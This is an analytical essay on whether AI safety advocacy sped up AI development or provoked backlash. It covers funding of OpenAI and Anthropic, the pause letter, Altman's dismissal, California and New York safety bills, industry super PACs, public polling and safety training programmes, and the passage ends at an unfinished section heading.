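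Some safety advocates opposed OpenAI from the start. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court records warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger, and sent him a Scott Alexander essay making that case. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AGI, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

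### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on how that went than any organisation working only on safety. That forecast has held up well. Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the same page that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

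According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its nonprofit raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's grant, that grant made up a little over a fifth of the total.

One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which must be right because OpenAI had already started. The commenter thought it most likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and set up its for-profit arm before 2019. On that view, the grant slightly delayed OpenAI's move towards business. This fits Field's account of the trial exhibits, in which Altman reportedly said in 2017 that Karnofsky was annoyed by the plan to go commercial and might offer more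 money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

Another commenter objected that Open Philanthropy's grant might have mattered even though OpenAI already existed. He compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a big investor. Without the grant, OpenAI would have had about $105 million, enough for 105 draws, giving it a 1 − 0.99^105, or 65%, chance of at least one success. With the grant, it would have had about $135 million and a 74% chance. If OpenAI could have spent the $1 billion its backers had announced, success would have been practically certain with or without the grant.

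The 1% is invented, so the nine-point difference isn't an estimate, but the example shows that the grant's effect depends on how much other money was available. The trial exhibits include evidence about that. Musk had promised in 2015 to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, but by August 2017 he was withholding his usual $5 million a quarter. The grant's $10 million a year replaced about half of what he had been giving, at a time when OpenAI had few other sources of money. But Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million in 2016, and it invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy, though perhaps with less freedom to choose its terms.

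### Who else would have built large language models?

OpenAI did most to speed up the race by training larger and larger language models. Researchers at Google published the design these models use, the transformer, in June 2017, and anyone could copy it, but OpenAI scaled it up further and faster than others did. Amodei led the teams that built GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he insisted on scaling up quickly when some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic helped write "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, training data and model size.

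In a January 2018 email that Field summarises, Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be making things worse, because Google could easily copy OpenAI's advances and use them at a larger scale.

There are good reasons to think others would have made the same advances without OpenAI. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. He expected such hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. That was far too optimistic, but computing did get cheaper, so each year more companies could afford to attempt the same work.

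Other companies also trained big models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Within a year, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. In January 2020, months before GPT-3, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena. Google wouldn't release it, and two of Meena's main developers left to found Character.AI. That company opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

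This is strong evidence against the idea that nobody else would have built a ChatGPT for many years. It doesn't prove that OpenAI made no difference, because all these models came after GPT-2 and their developers knew about it. GPT-3 was also ten times as large as Microsoft's model. Hao reports that GPT-3 alerted researchers at other companies while their executives remained unmoved, and that Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, failed to persuade his superiors to invest much more in language models. Google had the technology and the computers but apparently little desire to hurry, and it treated the matter as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out.

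### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders didn't need anyone to interest them in AI. Amodei disliked how Microsoft's money was changing OpenAI's direction, and Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and in 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic. Without Anthropic, most of them would presumably have kept building large models at OpenAI or elsewhere.

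People close to the safety movement supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first round of $124 million and that the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, led the second round in 2022. His firm put in $500 million for shares without voting rights. Anthropic listed Tallinn as an investor in that round too.

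Tallinn has defended his decision to invest in Anthropic. He says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the beginning, perhaps at a better price. As he understands it, the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He grants that having investors who shared their concerns may have helped them recruit. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, so he has more to spend if AI moves fast, which is when he thinks the money is most needed. He discussed the ethics of the investment with Yudkowsky and the head of MIRI before making it. He accepts that asking why he invests in something he fears is "a fair criticism", but he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

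Tallinn's point about fundraising is plausible for Anthropic's first round. Cohere, a language-model company that former Google researchers founded without support from the safety movement, raised $40 million in September 2021 and $125 million five months later. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, so he could surely have raised at least as much. The point is weaker for Bankman-Fried's $500 million, which was four times Cohere's second round and came as technology investors were becoming cautious. By 2023, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, Anthropic had no trouble raising money. If the movement's investors did speed Anthropic up, they did so mainly in 2022.

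### "Moderate accelerationists"

A critic who has helped to run the AI Safety Camp training programme argues that Anthropic's founders had been acting "in effect as moderate accelerationists" since their time at OpenAI. They scaled up GPT, published the method, and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made the models easy to sell. Then they started a company that promised to put safety first and competed with OpenAI on capabilities. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available.

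The critic disputes three justifications that people in this circle gave for their actions. One was that progress was inevitable. He replies that Google was holding back and that Chinese companies would not have taken the lead. Another was that safety-minded researchers should build the most capable models first, so that they would have time to make them safe before anyone released them. He replies that OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 almost at once and that every publication helped competitors.

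The remaining justification is to avoid what AI researchers call a hardware overhang. If developers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, someone may later use all that computing power at once, and AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. Building large models early would spread the change over more years. The critic replies that a reckless company could make the same argument, and that Altman later tried to raise vast sums for new chip factories, which would add hardware rather than use up what already existed.

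The critic's objection to publishing the scaling laws is persuasive. Even if someone else would eventually have found them, people who wanted more time for safety research had little reason to give them to competitors. His claim that no other company was prepared to train transformers on this scale is less persuasive, given what Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had built by early 2020. He admits that he left out other good things Anthropic's staff have done. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that it was one-sided, but gave only a few examples.

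Anthropic did hold back in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of its chatbot Claude and chose not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. A race began anyway. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT after its leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If they are right, Anthropic sped up the race by building a chatbot, even though it hadn't released it.

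### Estimates of the acceleration

Several people have tried to put numbers on all this. They aren't all estimating the same thing.

| What came sooner, and why | Estimate | How the person arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's and DeepMind's work on scaling language models, because of GPT-3 | 6 months (90% interval: 1 to 18) | Judgement after case studies of similar models |
| A product like ChatGPT, because of OpenAI | 3 to 7 years | A guess, on the view that few other organisations would have tried |
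| A product like ChatGPT, because of OpenAI | About 6 months | A guess at how close Google and others were to a release |
| AGI, because ChatGPT attracted investment | 1 to 2 weeks | A guess that ChatGPT raised total AI investment by 2% to 5% |
| AGI, because ChatGPT attracted investment and rivals | 8 to 16 weeks | The same reasoning, with more weight on the race between companies |
| Advanced AI, because of Anthropic | 3 to 5 months | A guess that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 early to stay ahead |

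None of these estimates is sound enough to count as a measurement. The person who guessed three to seven years called it "eyeballing". The estimate for GPT-3 is the best, because it comes from a study of how similar models spread and gives a range that reflects its uncertainty. But even the researcher who made it couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the publication itself, from inside knowledge or from the later hype.

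A delay to a product is also different from a delay to AGI. In a 2023 exchange about the last estimate in the table, a defender of careful AI companies argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, its research would have continued and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive. The critic replied that an early release brings in money and talent, which produce better models, which bring in more money. Because these effects compound, he thought three months was closer to a minimum. The defender answered that investors would have become excited at some point anyway, so it wasn't clear how exciting them three months earlier could bring AGI forward by more than three months.

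How much an early idea matters also depends on whether ideas or computing power are holding AI back. Suppose advanced AI arrives once the necessary ideas exist and computing is cheap enough. If the ideas are ready in year I and the computing in year C, then

arrival = max(I, C)

where max means the later of the two. Say OpenAI's work moved I from 2033 to 2030. If C is 2028, AI arrives three years sooner. If C is 2032, it arrives one year sooner, and if C is 2035, OpenAI's work makes no difference to the date. In that last case, people would even benefit from seeing the early versions sooner, because they would have longer to study them. In reality companies can partly make up for weak ideas with more computing, and excitement about AI moves C forward as well, because it pays for chips. So OpenAI's effect is unlikely to be zero.

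A reasonable guess is that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived several months to two years later. A delay of seven years seems unlikely because Character.AI also built a chatbot, but Google was reluctant to release its own, so a delay of only a few weeks seems unlikely too. Safety advocates aren't responsible for all of this speedup, since Altman, Sutskever and Microsoft also contributed a great deal. The effect on the date of AGI could be much smaller, or it could be larger if the race that ChatGPT set off keeps compounding.

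### Did the companies get better leaders?

If someone was going to build these companies anyway, it may have been good to have people in charge who worried about the consequences. DeepMind and OpenAI both took steps that few ordinary technology companies would have taken. When DeepMind was for sale, its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so the founders sold to Google. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2018 it promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

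These arrangements proved weaker than their designers hoped. DeepMind later failed to win more independence from Google, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. Still, the person who guessed that OpenAI had brought advanced AI three to seven years closer ranked it at around the 90th percentile of the companies that might have existed in its place, though he didn't think this made up for the lost time.

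Other defenders think critics care too much about small delays. One argues that if everyone who worried about AI refused to work on it, progress would slow only a little, and the people still building it would be those who worried least. Another says that much of the alignment research done before large language models turned out to be irrelevant to them, so a few more years without such models might not have helped much. The work of the companies' own alignment teams also supports the defenders' case.

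But safety-minded founders also added competitors, rather than only replacing other leaders. Musk helped start OpenAI because he didn't trust DeepMind under Google, Amodei started Anthropic because he didn't trust Altman, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after he stopped trusting OpenAI. Each new company could plausibly claim to be safer than the last, and each gave the others another reason to hurry. Even if every one of these founders was more careful than a typical executive, four companies racing each other may be more dangerous than one or two with average leaders.

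*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a fictional history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Language models take over office work in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's actual release, and nobody discusses catastrophic risks. Its author is wary of treating the story as evidence, but it's a useful reminder that a world without the safety movement would have lacked the warnings as well as the companies.

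The advocates could have done some of the things they did and not others. Yudkowsky could have written the same essays without introducing Hassabis to Thiel, and Open Philanthropy could have paid for alignment research without funding OpenAI. It would have been harder for Tallinn to donate to AI safety without investing in AI companies, since those investments help pay for his donations.

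## Did public campaigns, the OpenAI board's action and safety bills cause backlash?

Some people who feared AI helped start AI companies, while others tried to slow those companies down or persuade governments to regulate them. Critics think these attempts also backfired, because they put the public off, drove away the movement's allies and gave the industry a reason to fight back.

In May 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen declared the AI safety movement dead in a Bloomberg column, which the Irish Times ran as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*. He pointed out that a campaign to pause AI development had made no progress, that Senate leaders wanted to fund AI research and stay ahead of China, and that companies were competing harder than ever. The critics seemed to be right then, but we can now compare Cowen's verdict with two and a half years of later events.

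### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. No company announced a pause, and Musk was setting up xAI at the time.

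So the letter failed, but it backfired only if it made companies train faster or governments less willing to act, and there is little sign of either. In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, which suggests the letter barely affected its plans. In May he, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped by making the subject respectable, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also alarmed people, and I know of no way to separate their effects from the letter's.

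Daron Acemoglu, an economist who signed the letter, later predicted that AI would add only modestly to the world's output. Cowen took this as a sign that the fear was fading. But the letter also warned about propaganda and lost jobs, and people can worry about those without expecting AI to transform the economy.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four included Sutskever and two people with ties to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Many commentators took the dismissal for a coup by people who were afraid of AI. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at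 roughly $86 billion. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

At the time, the safety movement seemed to have thrown away its best position in the industry. Later evidence has made the directors' reasons look better, though not their planning. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever described a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. A law firm working for the new board concluded that Altman was removed because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that his conduct hadn't required his removal.

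Although the directors had good reasons for the dismissal, it seems the most likely of the public episodes to have backfired. If they had done nothing, Toner and McCauley would probably have kept their seats and had a say when OpenAI restructured as a more conventional company in 2025. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of influence when it gave OpenAI $30 million. But the seats carried less influence than people had thought, because the staff and Microsoft could overrule the board on anything they cared about enough. How much was lost depends on how many later decisions two safety-minded directors could have changed, and that may not be many.

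### SB 1047 and the laws that replaced it

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophe. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Cowen complained about a California bill that would require "pre-approval" for advanced systems. If he meant SB 1047, he was exaggerating, because developers would have had to certify their own compliance but would not have needed the state's approval for each model.

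OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Both houses passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size, regardless of how people used them. He also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that drew on their report.

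| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
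| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom's objection to judging models by size can't have been his whole reason for the veto. The new bill mainly dropped the duties that could have stopped a release or cost a company serious money.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. When the law takes effect in January 2027, companies will still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will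 oversee them.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a real loss, because California would otherwise have audits and a ban on dangerous releases by now. But the bill itself backfired only if California would have had stronger rules had nobody proposed it, which seems unlikely. Newsom set up his expert group as part of the veto, and Wiener built SB 53 from what survived of SB 1047. Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047 and never fully endorsed it, but it did endorse SB 53, which may have seemed mild after the earlier bill. Perhaps a modest bill in 2024 would have passed with less of a fight, a year before SB 53 did. In that case SB 1047 delayed regulation by a year, which is a smaller failure than critics had in mind in the autumn of 2024.

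### The industry's response

The industry's later push against state AI laws is better evidence of backlash. In 2025 its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then.

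The industry also put money into elections. In August 2025 Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started with about $100 million. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

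Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and lost a congressional primary in New York in June. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. By either count, this primary accounted for more than a quarter of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole cycle.

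Bores lost his election after writing an AI safety law and facing industry opposition, but his defeat isn't clear evidence of backlash. Public First outspent the industry super PAC Leading the Future, so money alone can't explain the result, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores himself thought the spending had drawn attention to AI.

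By the autumn the networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent the most on any such race, $4.8 million, to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in November to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger about data centres helped the Democrats to win Congress.

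Not all of this counts as a victory for AI safety. Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, in a year when Republicans did badly generally, and people who vote against a data centre are often thinking about their electricity bills. But the results are evidence against the idea that safety bills had provoked an unbeatable opponent. The industry would also have had reasons to organise without SB 1047. In May 2024, four months before the veto, Cowen already described hundreds of state bills as the biggest obstacle to AI, and many of those had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

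### Anthropic's draft bill

Meanwhile, Congress had started to combine overriding state laws with federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which one safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. The two representatives introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

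In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under the draft the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators would check companies' models, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI.

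Safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

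Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He added that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that when people circulate a bill, others understand them to be asking for what is in it. Amodei has also publicly asked the federal government to impose rules he designed on all frontier companies. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported in December that people outside Anthropic had responded coolly to his proposals.

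This time the backlash came from the safety movement, against Anthropic, a company that many people in the movement had founded and funded. It also shows that safety advocates had come to expect more from legislation. SB 53 doesn't provide for outside evaluators or let California block a release, but by October 2026 advocates saw a bill with weak versions of both as a betrayal. They now held Anthropic to the standard of the FRONTIER Act, whose first draft one safety group had considered too weak in June.

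### Cowen's verdict, two and a half years later

Cowen correctly predicted that the federal government would be more interested in building AI than in restraining it, and that the rush of state bills would lead to a push for a single federal law. But the AI safety movement, which he had declared dead, has since helped pass laws in California and New York, and Hashim lists a third in Illinois.

In October 2024, SB 1047 would have looked like a damaging defeat, but a year later it could have been seen as the first draft of SB 53. It may look like a damaging defeat again if Congress passes a weak law in 2027 that overrides state laws. The assessment therefore depends on the date chosen, and critics who stop in 2024 are as selective as defenders who stop in September 2025. Judgments of the OpenAI board's firing of Altman have changed less, because the directors who lost their seats never got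 them back.

The movement may also have done harm by succeeding in getting the government's attention. Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous drones, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned against the company and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. Landau-Taylor had predicted something similar.

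The dispute is real, but Marcus's explanation of it depends on his view that advocates oversold a mediocre technology. That view is hard to maintain now that AI has become so much more capable. A defence secretary who could see what the models did had little need for a safety advocate to explain why he might want them, and the companies' salespeople were in Washington too. The warnings may have made officials pay attention earlier, but nobody has shown how much earlier.

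### Does activism put people off?

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to training more powerful models, began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has held small protests in several countries. Some people who share its aims wish it would stop. They think the public associates activists with blocked roads and damaged paintings, so even polite marchers will make AI safety less credible. Others worry more that the movement's own culture will lead activists to oppose useful alignment research, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power.

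Public support for AI regulation has grown, which suggests that activism did not turn the public against regulation. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a period that includes the pause letter, and was still 50% in 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% favoured more regulation, up six points in ten months, and 12% favoured less. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. In another survey, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

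These polls rule out a large backlash, but not a small one. If support for regulation would have reached 70% without any protests, the protests lowered it by four points even though it rose overall. The activists can't take credit for the rise either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, too few to move national opinion much in either direction.

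Bad news about AI itself probably matters more. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support stopping AI development altogether.

Experiments on other movements test the effects of protest more directly. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. People who learned of harmful or highly disruptive protests identified less with the cause. But in 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that radical groups can increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 people in total. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description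 of a radical group varied. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more because it seemed reasonable by comparison.

Both results can be true, since people may dislike the radicals and warm to the moderates at the same time. The increase in support for moderates is less dependable, though. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about protests over university catering (485 participants) and fracking (455). The radicals increased support for the moderates in the catering experiment, but in the fracking experiment they only reduced support for themselves.

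Field evidence suggests that the effect is small. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose by two or three percentage points. The study had no comparison group, so other news that fortnight might explain some of the rise.

None of these experiments was about AI, and PauseAI doesn't fit them well. Simpson and his colleagues found that radical tactics produced the effect and that a radical agenda alone did not. PauseAI has a radical demand but holds lawful marches. On this evidence, it probably does little to make the people who wrote SB 53 look moderate or to drive others away from them.

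### The example of environmentalism

Backlash could also come more slowly, if AI safety became associated with one party, as environmentalism did in the United States. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 the figures were 76% and 42%, widening the gap from four points to 34.

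Researchers who study this split mostly attribute it to party leaders and to a campaign by conservative think tanks to cast doubt on the science. Al Gore championed the issue, the Kyoto treaty could have raised energy prices, and voters followed the politicians they already trusted. Protesters seem to have contributed less.

AI regulation is still popular in both parties. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans support it. Two years earlier, in the control group of *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, 39% of Republicans supported a ban on AI, compared with 28% of Democrats. The questions are too different to show that the parties have switched positions, but the earlier result suggests that support for restricting AI isn't inherently left-wing.

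If the environmental precedent holds, politicians and donors are the people to watch. A Republican president is attacking state AI laws, and Democrats have just won an election partly on anger about data centres. Safety advocates may have little control over what politicians and donors do, but they can choose their own allies. Alex McCoy, an organiser interviewed by Transformer, wants them to ally with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht replies that such a coalition will drop extinction risk from its demands, and that a clumsy popular movement could squander the experts' credibility and the public's vague goodwill.

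### The attack on Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about the existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public forum on the chat service Discord. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

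The attack makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction is harmless. Violence can seem justified to someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone. Some advocates have also been careless in what they say. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language. Violence can also set a cause back politically. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. That estimate may not apply to an attack by one man, since the protests took place in more than a hundred cities.

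A single case is very weak evidence of how common such attacks are. If attacks by people with some link to PauseAI occur independently and at a steady rate, one attack in three years is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 per three years (95% confidence interval).

Even if we knew the exact rate, we wouldn't know whether PauseAI had raised it. The man who was arrested could have read the same arguments in Yudkowsky's books or in *Time*, and his 34 messages in two years don't suggest he was central to the group. Transformer points out that decades of alarming climate messages have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives, and argues that political organising gives frightened people something better to do. That is plausible, but we wouldn't hear about anyone PauseAI talked out of violence, as we did about the man who was arrested.

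## Did training programmes add researchers the field would have lacked?

Defenders of the AI safety movement count training programmes among its main achievements. By one count, donors have given at least $70 million to programmes that prepare people for careers in the field. Most trainees seem to go on to work in AI safety. But some would have done so anyway, and a programme could have helped those people only by getting them started sooner or improving their work.

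### How MATS works

MATS, a research fellowship that Stanford students started as a part-time project in 2021, is among the largest and best-known training programmes. Fellows spend 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, on a research project with a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a safety organisation. Each fellow also gets a research manager. MATS is offering its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month of computing power (MATS, 2026). MATS says about three-quarters of fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

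In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. It used a language model to screen and score applicants, then sent about 600 of the highest scorers to mentors, who ranked the people they wanted.

MATS (2026) has 527 alumni. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active.

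The field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. In the most detailed count, the number of technical researchers rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500. Technical research, which MATS mainly trains people for, therefore grew more slowly than the rest of the field.

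That count is rough. It covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and several Chinese groups. It also includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, although a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but she based this on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies.

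Even with an exact headcount, we couldn't work out what the programmes contributed, because ChatGPT came out in the middle of this growth and would have drawn people to the subject anyway.

### Asking people how they got into the field

In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, what had most influenced their careers. The results cover 329 people, who could each name four influences of any kind, including a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder's field-building team supported. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Eleven percent named Yudkowsky's writing, which critics blame for inspiring the founders of AI companies. Only six people named MATS, which was then less than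 two years old.

The funder asked this question without a list of answers to choose from, so people weren't just ticking familiar names. But it drew the sample largely from people already in the field or close to it, so someone who went to a university group, disliked it and became an accountant had little chance of being asked.

Asking researchers what influenced them also doesn't show whether they would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers name a programme. If 50 of the 60 would have found another way in, the programmes added 10 researchers, and if only 10 would have, they added 50. The survey result is 60% in both cases. One Coefficient Giving staff member credits a career grant and a fellowship with making him useful much faster, but thinks he would probably have ended up in AI policy eventually. A survey like this would count him the same as someone who had never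 heard of AI safety before a friend brought them to a meeting.

80,000 Hours cites the 60% as evidence that the field would have grown much less without active recruitment. That may be true, but the figure can't establish it, and 80,000 Hours is one of the organisations people named.

### What MATS alumni report

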